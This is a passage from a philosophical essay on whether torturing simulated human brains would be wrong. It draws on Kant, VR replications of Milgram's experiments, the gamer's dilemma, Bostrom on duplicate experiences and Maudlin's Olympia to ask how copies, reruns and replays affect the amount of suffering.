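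For the ordinary sim, continued torture may be worse than deletion. Suppose the agency has finished an experiment and must either delete the sim or keep it running for more torture. Someone who thinks only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse would say deletion is kinder, since the sim has only agony ahead. Singer's view about who counts doesn't commit anyone to this view, as Smithies notes, but people often hold both. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Chalmers says that consciousness may have some value of its own, and that it could be monstrous to kill a being even if its death reduced total suffering. But he was talking about a being that suffers only occasionally, and a sim facing only torture might well ask to be deleted.

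## If the simulated humans feel nothing, is anything still wrong?

An unconscious sim might use the same words as a conscious one to beg the agency to delete it, but nobody would be better off if the agency agreed. Suppose the agency's sims have no experience and no moral status. (Anyone who thinks plans and desires can give a being moral status without experience will reject the second assumption.) Chalmers says torturing such sims would "perhaps" be acceptable. If it is still wrong, it must be because of something about the torturers or what they will do next, not because of any harm to the sims.

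### Cruel habits

Kant thought that animals have no moral status because they aren't rational, so nobody can wrong a dog. He condemned cruelty to dogs anyway, because he thought people who are insensitive to animals' suffering are more likely to treat humans badly. Philosophers call this an indirect duty, because it concerns the dog but we owe it to other people. Sparrow (2020) calls Kant's reasoning the "cruel habits" argument in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*.

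A beaten dog cries and flinches much as a beaten person does, so someone who learns to ignore the dog's cries may learn to ignore a person's. A sim with a working human brain resembles a person far more closely, since it can plead in sentences and ask about its children. If Kant was right about dogs, the agency's staff should be in more danger of becoming callous toward people than anyone who beats dogs.

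Whether he was right is an empirical question, and people have debated it for decades in arguments about violent films, video games and pornography. According to Sparrow, many social psychologists find it obvious that such material affects behaviour, while many scholars of games and culture see little or no evidence of this and point to the lack of any visible effect on national crime rates. He thinks both camps are so entrenched that an argument that assumes such an effect will only persuade people who already agree. But he also notes that engineers who build robots to teach children can hardly deny that what we do with robots shapes what we do elsewhere.

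The agency's staff are not much like the people in that dispute. A teenager who shoots strangers in a game is playing in his spare time, while an interrogator would spend every working day hurting something that pleads like a person, with his superiors' approval. That is closer to job training, and surgeons and soldiers do train in virtual reality. But what surgeons carry over from a simulator is skill, and Kant's argument depends on callousness carrying over too.

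### Shocking a virtual woman

Psychologists have studied how people feel while they hurt a victim they know isn't real. They based this research on Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s, in which he told volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The volunteers didn't know that the shocks were fake and that the stranger was working with Milgram. In one version, 65% of the 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

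Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, replaced the stranger with a computer-generated woman and told the participants so. Participants sat at a shock machine in a room with images projected on its walls and floor, and read out words for the woman to answer. Each of the 20 times she answered wrongly or not at all, they were supposed to turn up the voltage and press a button. One group saw and heard her protest, demand to stop and then slump forward. The other group met her for a few seconds and then received her answers as text, without protests.

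| | Saw and heard her | Read her answers as text |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 11 |
| Stopped before the last shock | 6 | 0 |
| Stopped or said they had wanted to | 12 | 1 |
| Average heart rate at rest, then at the end of the test | 70.2, then 78.0 | 77.7, then 78.7 |
| Median wait before declaring her silence "incorrect", near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

The waiting times are the most informative figures in the table, because participants had no reason to wait. When the woman stared and said nothing, they were supposed to treat her silence as a wrong answer. Yet eight of those who could see her read the question out again. Two people admitted they had stressed the right word to help her. Several said they could continue only by reminding themselves that nothing was really happening.

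The woman was not especially well animated, and nobody could have mistaken her for a human being. But in a pilot in which she showed no discomfort, one of the three participants thought he saw some.

The study was small, and five of the twelve who wanted to stop knew Milgram's work well. Slater and colleagues also excluded someone who had quit after five shocks, so six is, if anything, a low count of those who quit. Because the hidden woman never protested, the comparison can't separate the effect of seeing her from the effect of hearing her object.

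Twelve years later, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, ran a revised version in which 40 male students had to give shocks to a virtual man. Six quit. The researchers measured how loudly each participant read the correct word compared with the others, and had 20 other men do the same reading task with no victim in the room. Those who had to give shocks emphasized the correct word more. Half of the 40 had also been prompted to think about what they liked about science, and they probably hesitated more before the last shocks and gave more help than the rest, although they reported less stress. The researchers conclude that perpetrators can care about their victims while they harm them.

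People show less sympathy for robots, at least simple ones. When Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues repeated Milgram's procedure with a robot as the victim, every participant went to the maximum voltage. In another of their experiments, people had to switch off a robot that pleaded with them, and they hesitated about three times as long if it had been clever and agreeable than if it had been neither. The same group also had people smash a small crawling robot with a hammer. How intelligent the robot seemed affected how destructively they behaved, though the researchers admitted that practical problems had compromised their data.

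These results support only half of Kant's argument. They show that people respond to an imitation of suffering somewhat as they respond to suffering, even when they know it isn't real. The argument also requires that repeatedly overriding this response makes people treat real human beings worse, and none of these experiments tested that. Slater's participants spent about 20 minutes in the virtual room, and the researchers checked them for ill effects before they left but did not follow their conduct afterwards. Perhaps the closest evidence is *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*, which found that people who had experienced virtual harassment from the victim's side were later less willing to go along with a group in a virtual Milgram scenario. So a virtual experience can change what someone does later, but in this study the later victim was also virtual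 and the change was for the better.

Gonzalez-Franco's result weakens Kant's argument in another way. Kant assumed that people harm others because they have become insensitive. But if someone can wince, try to help and still press the button, an interrogator might remain just as sensitive and still torture a real prisoner because his superiors told him to.

### Harm to the interrogators

Virtual reality attracts psychologists partly because it lets them avoid the rules that ended Milgram's line of research. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review from December 2025, lists torture among the things researchers can simulate but could never stage. In *Ethical issues with simulating the Bridge problem in VR*, Ramirez and LaBarge (2020) argue that such experiments either won't work or will be wrong to run.

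Ramirez and LaBarge's main example is the footbridge case, in which you can stop a trolley from killing five people only by pushing a large man into its path. To learn what people would really do, researchers have to give them a "virtually real" experience, one they treat as if it were real. The scene must look and feel as it would to a human body, and things in it must behave as they do in the actual world. In the original story, you know about trolleys and realise for yourself that the man's body would stop this one. In a 2016 simulation, however, a disembodied voice told participants that they could push him. They might have taken the voice for an engineer, God or the experimenter, and felt less responsible for what they did. Ramirez and LaBarge doubt that any design can give people the idea without a similar prompt.

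If somebody manages it, they say, the experience could traumatise participants and would teach them to see a bystander as a way of stopping a trolley. They say simulated torture in a ticking-bomb scenario could also be traumatic. Getting proper consent would be difficult, because people who know what is coming behave differently. Ramirez and LaBarge (2018), in *Real moral problems in the use of virtual reality*, had already proposed an "Equivalence Principle": if it would be wrong to let people have an experience in reality, it is wrong to let them have it in a virtually real form.

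Their evidence for trauma is thin. They cite Slater's study, where one worried participant kept calling "Hello?" to the silent woman and all the participants reported negative feelings. This shows distress rather than trauma, and Slater's team says it made sure any distress would pass. The principle is also too broad, at least without its stated limits. Setting fire to a trainee pilot's engine in mid-air would be wrong only because she might die, and a flight simulator removes that danger. Similarly, most of what is wrong with making someone torture a prisoner is what happens to the prisoner, and without a prisoner only the effect on the person made to do it remains.

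That effect still matters. The agency can ignore the first half of the dilemma, because it wants to know how the sims react, and a simulated brain responds to simulated signals whether or not the scene would fool a visitor. The second half applies to the agency's own employees, who would watch convincing human agony for months. The agency owes it to them to at least warn them and let them opt out.

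But the agency could easily avoid the problem. Only one of the eleven people in Slater's text group wanted to stop. If the staff saw only columns of figures, or if the program ran by itself at night, there would be little to distress or harden anyone.

### Cruelty without a victim

In *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, Sparrow (2023) thinks that we can criticise the interrogators however the work affects them later, because such acts express attitudes that are wrong in themselves. His approach is virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that asks what sort of person would do such a thing.

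In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video of a man kicking Spot, a four-legged robot, to show that it can keep its balance. Many viewers commented that they felt sorry for the robot or that the kick was cruel. Sparrow admits that not everyone agrees, and offers examples that more people will find disturbing. In one, a man beats a lifelike robot dog, which cowers and yelps, and he gets angrier until he "kills" it with a baseball bat. In another, a man owns two robot butlers, one white and one black. He is always polite to the white one but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it.

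Sparrow argues that a vice such as cruelty consists partly of feelings and fantasies. Only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, so enjoying it shows that he is cruel. It makes little difference that he can't hurt the robot. We think almost as badly of an attempted murderer as of a murderer, even if the attempt was hopeless.

The virtue argument seems right about an interrogator who looks forward to the screams, and about one who mistakenly believes the sims are in agony and carries on anyway. But the man who kicked Spot was demonstrating how well it balanced, and engineers who crash-test cars aren't cruel to the dummies. An analyst who knows the sims feel nothing, dislikes the work and keeps the sound off is more like the engineers. She might be cold, but the argument gives no reason to call her cruel. So it gives grounds to condemn some of the agency's staff for their motives,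 but leaves open whether someone with better motives could do the same job without acting wrongly.

Sparrow doesn't think that being nice to a robot is admirable. He argues that kindness takes practical wisdom, which includes knowing who can benefit from it. Nobody with that knowledge would pat a robot dog for the dog's sake. On this view, an interrogator who enjoys the screams of a sim that feels nothing deserves blame, but one who spares it earns no credit. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh disagrees. He argues that vice takes practical wisdom too, because you can't deliberately harm a robot without knowing where it is vulnerable.

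Wang, Bartneck and colleagues tested whether ordinary people share Sparrow's intuition (*Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026). They gave 146 American adults short stories about people treating robots well or badly, and asked how virtuous each character was and how permissible the behaviour was. They report that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

This result is less certain than it sounds. Answers to the three questions about permissibility were barely consistent with one another, scoring 0.288 on a standard measure where researchers usually want 0.7 or more. The case for symmetry rests on a cubic curve fitting the answers best, but a cubic curve can easily be steeper at one end of the scale than at the other. People do seem to judge others, both favorably and unfavorably, for how they treat robots, but that doesn't settle whether they are right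 to do so.

### The gamer's dilemma

Many people who would be appalled by the agency's torture chamber enjoy killing computer-controlled characters in games. In 2009 the philosopher Morgan Luck turned a similar double standard into a puzzle called the gamer's dilemma. Gamers think virtual murder is fine because nobody is really harmed, but nobody is really harmed in virtual paedophilia either, and hardly anyone accepts that. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Gamer's Dilemma* (2014), anyone who accepts virtual murder will find it difficult to condemn virtual paedophilia.

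Aeon's *Brutality is common in video games, but not sexual violence. Why?* (2018) lists torture with child abuse, racism and sexual violence as virtual brutality that still makes us uncomfortable. This is curious, because most people don't think torturing someone is obviously worse than murdering them.

IEET's *The Gamer's Dilemma* describes an early reply by Christopher Bartel, who argued that virtual paedophilia is an instance of child pornography and virtual murder isn't. Even if he is right, his argument gives us no reason to treat a torture scene differently from a shooting.

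*Splintering the gamer's dilemma* makes a better argument. It argues that most people find virtual paedophilia repellent in a way that they don't find virtual murder, so we suspect that anyone who seeks it out has an immoral desire. The same may be true of torture. A player usually kills a guard to get past him, but seldom has much reason to make him suffer first, unless the player likes watching. This is essentially Sparrow's point about enjoyment, and it has the same limit, because an agency that wants data has a reason other than enjoyment to prolong the pain.

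Rami Ali argues in *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma* that some virtual murders are wrong and some virtual paedophilia is permissible, depending on the context in which the game presents the act, and that our intuitions miss this. If he is right, we should judge particular cases of simulated torture rather than simulated torture in general. For example, a game in which the player has to torture a prisoner and then learns that the confession was false could be a serious work about torture.

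The harshest reply is that the two cases are alike and both are wrong. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* argues that simulating a wrong is itself wrong, whatever its effect on the player's character or behaviour. This is the only reply on which the agency's project is wrong whatever the motives behind it. But it also implies that millions of people who play shooting games are doing something wrong, and most of them will be more confident that they aren't than they are of any premise in the argument.

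Part of the difference may be realism. Ramirez and LaBarge point out that games contain constant signs that they are games, such as a score or dead enemies that vanish, and they cite evidence that a simulation's design affects how players judge what they do in it. The agency's chamber would have no such signs. That explains why it would upset people more than an ordinary shooting game does, but it doesn't make the chamber morally worse.

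### Does moral status come from relationships?

Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, another philosopher of technology, would object to concluding that the sims have no moral status because we assume they feel nothing. Coeckelbergh's 2010 paper *Robot rights?* proposes that moral consideration depends on social relations, not on properties a being has on its own. Gunkel, who draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, argues that we meet others and have to respond to them before we know what goes on inside them. None of us has ever inspected another person's consciousness. We also treat a pet dog quite differently from a pig, and this has little to do with what we know about their brains.

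Slater's participants behaved much as this view predicts. They spoke up when the virtual woman asked them to, and called out to her when she went quiet. But the comparison group, who read her answers as text, raises a problem for the view. If the woman's moral status came from how people related to her, then she had some with the participants who could see her and little or none with those who read her answers. By the same reasoning, the agency could remove its sims' moral status by turning off the monitors.

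A defender can reply that turning off the monitors is itself a bad way of relating to the sims, since governments often keep their victims out of sight. But hiding those victims is bad because they are suffering and deserve better, and we have supposed that the sims neither suffer nor have anything to lose. Relationships seem a poor moral foundation if the stronger party can change them at will.

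The relational view is more attractive when nobody knows whether a being feels anything, because our response to it may then be our only basis for deciding how to treat it. That reason doesn't apply here, because we have assumed that the simulated humans feel nothing.

### What are the results for?

*Reality+* notes that even a simulation of lifeless galaxies can raise questions about how people use the knowledge they gain from it. Chalmers regards these as the ordinary ethical issues of science, but they may be the most serious issues when a spy agency studies torture.

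An organisation that wants to know how people react to torture may well intend to torture someone. In that case the simulation is preparation for a crime, and anyone who knowingly helps with it shares the blame. The UN Convention against Torture requires states to punish complicity in torture as well as torture itself. This objection doesn't depend on the sims, because the agency would be just as guilty if it had used old case files instead, though it might learn much more from a simulated brain, such as how long to keep a prisoner awake or which threat to make first.

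The agency might have a better purpose, such as preparing its own officers for capture or helping survivors recover. It might even discover that torture produces mostly false confessions and give it up. Practising on zombies could also spare prisoners, as computer models sometimes spare animals, provided it replaces practice on real people. But if the simulations make interrogators more effective and their superiors keener to order torture, there will be more victims.

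Knowledge that helps people withstand torture also helps others inflict it, even when it is gathered for defence. The two psychologists who designed the CIA's interrogation programme after 2001 had previously worked on military training that taught Americans to resist interrogation. A programmer who builds the agency's torture chamber for defensive purposes should consider who else could read the results.

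### How much of the horror is left?

Suppose the program runs overnight, and in the morning a clinic for torture survivors uses the figures to plan its treatments. Nobody has enjoyed anything cruel or had to watch it, and nobody will suffer as a result. If the sims really feel nothing, it is hard to say what is wrong with this. Now suppose the figures go to a secret prison instead. The project is horrific again, although nothing in the simulation has changed. Or suppose the figures go to the clinic, but one of the technicians stays late every night to listen to the screams. Something is wrong with the technician, and his employer should worry about him, but what he does is nowhere near as bad as torturing a person.

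So Chalmers is right to say "perhaps". If the simulated humans don't suffer, the torture chamber isn't horrific in itself, and how bad it is depends on who uses it and for what.

Most people would probably still be horrified. Slater's participants knew that the woman was a program, but their hearts beat faster when she protested. People react to the screams, and a zombie sim screams the same way a conscious one does, so we can't tell from our horror whether anyone is being wronged. Staff who had learned to ignore that horror would work just as calmly if the agency were wrong and its sims were conscious.

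## Do copies, reruns and resets add up to more torture?

Suppose the agency is wrong about its sims, and they are conscious and suffer. Unlike an interrogator with a human prisoner, the agency can save a sim's state, torture the sim for an hour, reload the saved state and run the same hour again, as often and as fast as its computers allow. How bad the programme is depends partly on how much suffering all those runs contain.

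Say the agency runs one hour of torture ten times from the same saved state, on a computer that simulates the brain at 100 times normal speed. Each run takes 36 seconds by the office clock, so the ten runs take six minutes. The total amount of torture depends on whether we count time as the simulated person experiences it or by the office clock, and on whether identical runs are separate experiences.

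| | Every run counts | Identical runs count once |
|---|---|---|
| Time as the sim lives it | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Time on the office clock | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |

The gap widens as the programme grows. A thousand such computers repeating that hour for a day would produce 2.4 million hours of torture, or about 274 years, if every run counts, but still one hour if identical runs count once.

### Speed and pauses

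In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen raises the possibility that digital people might experience far more subjective time than we do in the same amount of clock time. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the value of a pleasant or unpleasant experience depends on how long it lasts by the clock or for the person having it.

Clock time is a poor measure of how much a sim suffers. A digital computer works in steps, and if the staff stop it between two steps for a weekend, the sim notices nothing. It would be odd to say that it suffered all weekend. Running the program at half speed is much like adding a short pause after every step. If pauses contain no suffering, then changing the program's speed doesn't change the amount of suffering. At the slow pace of the Fudan model, simulating an hour of torture would take roughly three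 to five days, but the sim would still live through only one hour.

In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a computer that takes one step every thousand years and sits disassembled for the other 999. If running the right program is enough for consciousness, billions of years of this would add up to one ordinary conscious episode. Maudlin finds this very odd but can't turn that into an objection.

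The fast sim goes through an hour's worth of fear and pleading in 36 seconds. This is different from time seeming to drag. A dull lecture may seem endless, but the listener has no more thoughts in it than in any other hour. Whether torture is also worse when time drags is a separate question, which applies to human prisoners too.

One computer can also alternate between two sims, running a step of one and then a step of the other. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists Derek Shiller's questions about this interleaving, such as whether the two experiences would merge. The reasoning about pauses suggests they wouldn't. Each sim is paused while the computer works on the other, so there are two victims, each tortured for an hour.

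### Bostrom's argument for counting duplicates

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences that feel the same or share one experience. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. The question is about experiences rather than people, since one might think a single person could have two matching experiences at once. The question also covers reruns if we accept the point in *Logical Argument Against Computational Theories* that repeating a conscious state is like copying it to a later time.

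Bostrom supports Duplication with a case close to the agency's, in which someone is deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so the prospect of more pain is no reason not to make it. Torturing a person would also be less wrong, or not wrong at all, if an exact copy of the resulting brain state happened to exist somewhere else, which Bostrom finds far-fetched.

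Such copies may well exist. Bostrom thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case chance will produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Every possible agony would then already exist, and if Unification were true, neither torturing sims nor torturing an ordinary prisoner would add any pain.

He also has an argument about evidence. Suppose the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure it wrongly and read 3.1. Your reading of 2.7 is still good evidence, because correct readings are far more common than mistaken ones. If identical experiences count only once, correct readings are no longer more common, so your reading is not evidence of the true temperature.

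Bostrom also thinks Unification is hard to believe. If it were true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight because it had entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop again at 10:34.

In a 2008 mailing-list discussion of the paper, a contributor named Bruno called the argument from the infinite universe "not an argument, but wishful thinking". He has a point, because if a theory would make ethics futile, we have a reason to hope it is false, but not a reason to believe it is. Bostrom might answer that part of what we mean by "two experiences" is that they matter twice. But the argument from evidence is stronger, because anyone who gives up on measurement also gives up the cosmology that suggested an infinite universe.

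An infinite universe is awkward for Duplication too. If infinitely many copies of this agony already exist, then according to Duplication the agency causes a new agony without increasing the total amount in the universe. To condemn the agency, we have to care about both what people cause and the total, which most of us already do.

Bostrom found only one explicit opponent of the view that two identical brains have two experiences, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same signals. Surgeons swap small matching parts of the brains, one at a time, until all the tissue has changed ends. If you were one of these brains, you would end up at the other end of the table, though there was no moment at which you moved. Zuboff concludes that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that at every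 moment there were two lumps of tissue, each with its own experience, whether the brains changed places or only changed their material.

### Splitting a wire

A more ordinary reason to doubt Duplication is that two identical computers running side by side can look like one computer with thicker parts, and making every neuron in your head twice as thick wouldn't double your headaches.

Bostrom has a good way of telling the two apart. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that is running a sim. He draws an imaginary line down the middle of every wire, puts a thin sheet of insulation along it, then pulls the two halves far apart, so that one computer has become two. Drawing an imaginary line can't have created a second mind, and neither can moving parts that were already insulated from each other, so the insulation must have done it. From then on, if the inputs to one half had been different,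 that half would have run differently from the other.

By this test, a thick neuron is still one neuron because neither side can act separately. But an agency that ran a backup computer in step with the main one, in case the main one broke down, would be torturing two sims. Some people will find it incredible that a sheet of insulation can create a second experience of agony. The name "slicing problem" comes from Percy and Gomez-Emilsson, according to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, and their version involves a computer whose logic units use water.

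Insulation can also be imperfect, and Bostrom follows this thought to a strange conclusion. Suppose a computer's parts follow their rules only with a certain probability, and on one lucky run they all happen to do the right thing. If the parts are nearly reliable, the computer has run the program. If they are completely random, it has only imitated a run by accident. In between there is no natural place to draw the line, so Bostrom suggests that the run might contain a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85. The pain would feel just as bad as a whole one, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a toothache than when two people do. (He thinks the experience of Joe, Chalmers's half-replaced man, could fade in this way without Joe misdescribing anything.)

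One can also say that in these cases there is no fact about how many experiences there are. The agency can ignore this problem, since ordinary computers are reliable enough for each run to count as one experience.

### A flickering lamp

Suppose the ten runs are identical for fifty minutes, and then a lamp in the simulated cell flickers slightly differently in each. If Duplication is true, the total is ten hours, as it was before. If Unification is true, the first fifty minutes count once and the last ten minutes count ten times:

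$$50 + 10 \times 10 = 150 \text{ minutes}$$

That comes to two and a half hours, compared with one hour if the lamp had behaved the same way every time. If the lamp had flickered at the start, the total would have been ten hours. It is hard to believe that a lamp the sim barely notices could make the programme ten times worse.

A defender of Unification could say that only differences the sim can feel should count. This removes the jump for a single misfiring neuron, but not for the lamp. They could also say that similar experiences partly overlap, so that ten nearly identical hours come to slightly more than one hour. That makes the change more gradual, but the ten victims are now in separate cells having separate experiences. It is unclear why the resemblance should make their pain add up to less, when it would not do so for ten ordinary prisoners who reacted to torture in the same way.

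The agency would gain little from Unification in any case. If a program has no randomness and starts from the same state with the same inputs, the sim will react the same way every time, so the agency would learn nothing from the nine reruns. To learn something new, it would have to change the threat or the dose of pain. The runs would then differ, and both views would count them separately.

### Does restoring the saved state undo the torture?

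A puzzle from an internet forum begins with kidnappers who torture a man and then restore his body and brain to exactly the condition they found them in. One person replied that this was no worse than giving yourself a false memory of torturing someone, because the world ends up the same either way.

That reply covers only the after-effects of torture and leaves out the suffering itself. It is wrong for guards to torture a prisoner on the night before his execution, even though he has no later life for the torture to spoil. Likewise, in Dennett's example of an operation under a paralysing drug, the patient still suffers even though a second drug erases the memory.

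Resetting the sim spares it after-effects such as nightmares and dread of the next session. A sim that remembered all ten hours would probably be worse off than ten that each remembered nothing. But the agency reloads the saved state to get a fresh subject who hasn't learned what to expect, not out of kindness, much like a prison hospital that heals people so that the interrogators can start again. The reset also erases everything else the sim has done since the save, including any friendships it has formed, and leaves nobody who could complain.

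Scott Aaronson, the critic of integrated information theory, has imagined a more thorough way to undo the torture, which is to simulate it on a reversible computer and then run the computer backwards to its exact starting state. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a talk he offered for entertainment only, he asked whether the torture would then have happened, and what the "untorture" would feel like.

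Running the simulation backward wouldn't undo the torture, because the torture would already have happened. It is harder to say what the backward run feels like. The sim passes through the same states in the opposite order, so in each state it has the same beliefs and memories as it did the first time. If those states are painful in either order, running an hour of torture backward adds a second hour of torture.

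### Replaying a recording

The forum puzzle goes on to ask what counts as running a sim at all. In the next four cases, a computer does the following:

1. It calculates ten seconds of a sim's torture, over and over again.
2. It stores every moment of that calculation on disk, then loads the stored moments into memory one after another.
3. It does the same with encrypted moments, after somebody has lost the key.
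4. It does the same with moments encrypted by a random key as long as the data itself.

The last case amounts to writing random bytes into memory, which can hardly hurt anyone. With a key that long, some other key would turn the same bytes into a happy brain. Yet each case seems to change only a technical detail of the one before. If calculating the torture is wrong and writing random bytes is harmless, then at some point in the series there must no longer be a victim.

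Most of the people who replied thought the victim disappears at the second case, and there is a good reason to agree. In a calculation, the state of the brain at one moment brings about its state at the next. In a replay, the disk supplies every state, and the computer could load them in any order or leave half of them out. If the agency calculates its hour once and replays it nine times, it has tortured the sim for one hour and watched a very detailed film of it. (At one byte per synapse and a thousand steps per second, the film would fill 432 billion gigabytes, and one byte is probably too little.)

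Losing the key makes no moral difference in the third case, because a replay has no victim. Aaronson describes a harder case. Some kinds of encryption let a computer calculate with scrambled data without ever unscrambling it. If an agency ran a whole sim this way and threw away the key, nobody could ever find out what the sim was going through. But the calculation would still take place, with each state producing the next, so running it is more like torturing someone nobody can reach than like playing a film.

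The line between calculating and replaying blurs if the computer does both. At each step it might toss a coin to decide whether to work out the next state or read a stored copy. The states are the same either way, so nobody looking only at the results could tell which it had done. Some of those who replied found it troubling that so much could depend on a detail with no visible effects. But two programs can give the same results while working differently inside, and anyone who thinks consciousness depends on how a brain works should expect that difference to matter. A half-calculated run is harder to judge. It may contain fragments of the hour, or Bostrom's fractions may apply.

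### Tables and sums on paper

The agency could also look up its answers in a table that lists, for every state the brain could start in, the state it would reach after an hour of torture. Reading a row takes a moment and involves no pain. But unless the entries are lucky guesses, someone had to calculate the torture for every row. The agency would have tortured far more sims to make the table than the number of answers it could ever need from it.

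Smaller lookup tables are harder to judge. The agency might use one for each brain region, with the regions exchanging signals, or one for each neuron. A two-input logic gate is equivalent to a table with four rows, so at that scale looking things up is just a way of calculating. As the tables get smaller, more of the brain's activity consists of signals between them. At some point there is a victim again, though it may be impossible to say exactly where.

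Checking a run by hand raises the same difficulty. Suppose an employee has a printout of the simulation. If she starts from the first state and calculates each later state from her own results, she is running the sim on paper, and Chalmers would say that the paper system has experiences. (At one second per synapse, with 120 trillion synapses, a thousandth of a second of the sim's life would take her 3.8 million years.) She could instead take each state from the printout, calculate what should follow, and compare it with the next page. Her results would then never feed into one another, so a thousand colleagues could check different pages in any order. This is much closer to a replay, even though everyone is doing real calculations.

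### Maudlin's lazy machine

So far the difference between running and replaying has been about causes. Many computer scientists would instead say that a real run would have gone differently if the sim had received a different signal, while a replay would not have. Maudlin argues against this description.

Maudlin starts with a clockwork machine called Klara that runs a program for, say, a toothache. Its memory is a row of water troughs, in which a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them during one particular run. He then builds a simple arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying troughs just as Klara did. The arm would do this whatever was in the troughs, so it is replaying Klara's run rather than computing anything. Nobody who thinks consciousness comes from computing would say the arm has a toothache.

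Next, Maudlin puts a float in every trough and connects each float to its own copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds still. If a trough's contents differ from what the arm is set up for, the float moves and frees its copy of Klara, which takes over the run. The whole machine, called Olympia, would respond correctly to any contents, so it is running the program. But on this run every trough contains what the arm is set up for, so no float moves and the copies of Klara stay still throughout.

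Maudlin thinks this exposes a conflict between three claims:

1. Anything that runs the right program is conscious.
2. Nothing is conscious unless it is running some nontrivial program.
3. Two systems with the same physical activity have the same experiences.

The activity is the same with and without the frozen copies, so the third claim implies that Olympia has a toothache only if the bare arm does. But the first claim implies that Olympia has one, and the second implies that the arm doesn't. Maudlin illustrates the conflict by hanging a thin piece of metal between the motionless gears of each copy. The metal touches nothing, but it would jam the copy if the copy ever started. Olympia is therefore no longer running the program, and the toothache should vanish.

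One reply is to reject the third claim. Maloney (1999), in *Re: Implementation*, a mailing-list post, argues that a computation depends on the entire physical structure, including inactive parts, because removing them changes the program. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) similarly argues that a system has to check at every step whether it has gone off course, and that one that only "replays a movie" can't be conscious. This view is consistent, but it doesn't explain how an untouched piece of metal could end a toothache.

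*Conscious Computations* objects that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations that carry it out. That sounds right, but if the actual process is what matters, the idle copies still seem irrelevant.

Maudlin keeps the third claim and gives up the first. He thinks consciousness depends on how the active parts of a system affect one another, so a brain made of silicon or even water pipes might be conscious. Chalmers's account of functional organization also covers what the parts would do in situations that never arise, so he too has to explain why idle parts matter.

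This dispute matters less to the agency than one might expect. Everyone in it can agree that a replay feels nothing. In an ordinary run of a sim, the simulated neurons affect one another and would respond differently to different signals, so the run meets both sides' requirements. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) says that a system must itself have the right organization to be conscious, and that describing it as running the right computation isn't enough. That position is compatible with either requirement. Only a machine like Olympia would meet one requirement without the other, and no agency has a reason to build one.

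### If it can be copied, is anyone there?

These puzzles can also lead people to conclude that AI systems can't be conscious at all. Taylor Belrose (2026), a former AI researcher, reaches that conclusion in *AIs are not people*, arguing that every theory of AI consciousness leads to absurd results. Belrose contrasts software, which anyone can copy, reset and repeat, with living creatures, which can't be paused or backed up and whose experiences change them irreversibly. The argument is about AI, but it also covers sims, since they are programs too.

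If Belrose is right, the agency's programme contains no suffering however often it runs. But the puzzles don't support so strong a conclusion. Nobody can say exactly how many waves a lake has, but that doesn't mean it has none. Some of the puzzles also have fairly good answers, including the puzzle of how a calculation differs from a replay.

Belrose argues more directly that a thing's history often determines what it is. A perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, because it didn't come from the mint. Similarly, a living creature organises itself as it grows, while engineers impose a design on a computer. But money depends on its history because people have agreed that it should. Pain doesn't seem to depend on history in that way, since a burn hurts whether it came from a stove or a laboratory laser. A sim copied from an adult also has a history of growing up, through the person it was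 copied from.

It is hard to see why the mere possibility of a reset should stop anything from hurting. If surgeons learned to restore people to the state they were in yesterday, torture would still be painful. Belrose can answer that surgeons will never be able to do this, because living things don't work that way. Aaronson has explored a more precise version of that answer, in which the laws of physics might rule out a perfect copy of a brain but not of a program. On that view, a sim would lack consciousness because it could be copied, even if nobody ever copied it.

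But the agency could run two copies of the same sim and connect only one to a source of physical randomness that nobody can reproduce. That copy would be unrepeatable, although the random signals would be too faint to change anything it thinks or does. Both copies would scream under torture and describe the pain in the same words. If being impossible to copy makes the difference, adding the noise would turn a program into a victim. Belrose could require much more than noise, such as a living body that maintains itself, but that is Seth's argument from biology, and it would apply equally to a machine that nobody could copy.

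Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue more narrowly in *The Rights Monster* that even if today's leading AI systems were conscious, their consciousness wouldn't be the right kind for personhood, and that the swarm-like way these systems work makes the problem worse. Something similar might be true of a sim that existed in ten thousand copies, since it would be hard to decide which of them owned the original's house or how many votes they should have. But a being can suffer without being able to own a house or vote, as a dog does when somebody beats it.

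## How should one act when nobody can tell whether the sims are conscious?

When someone beats a dog and it yelps, hardly anyone doubts that the dog is in pain. The agency's sim screams just as convincingly and can say where it hurts, but philosophers and scientists disagree about whether it feels anything. The agency has no test that would settle the question, yet it must decide whether to start the program.

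Dung (2023) points out in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* that people who leave open whether their machines can suffer, and carry on as before, are in practice assuming that they can't. Waiting for better science would therefore be neutral only if the agency stopped the torture in the meantime.

### What do the screams prove?

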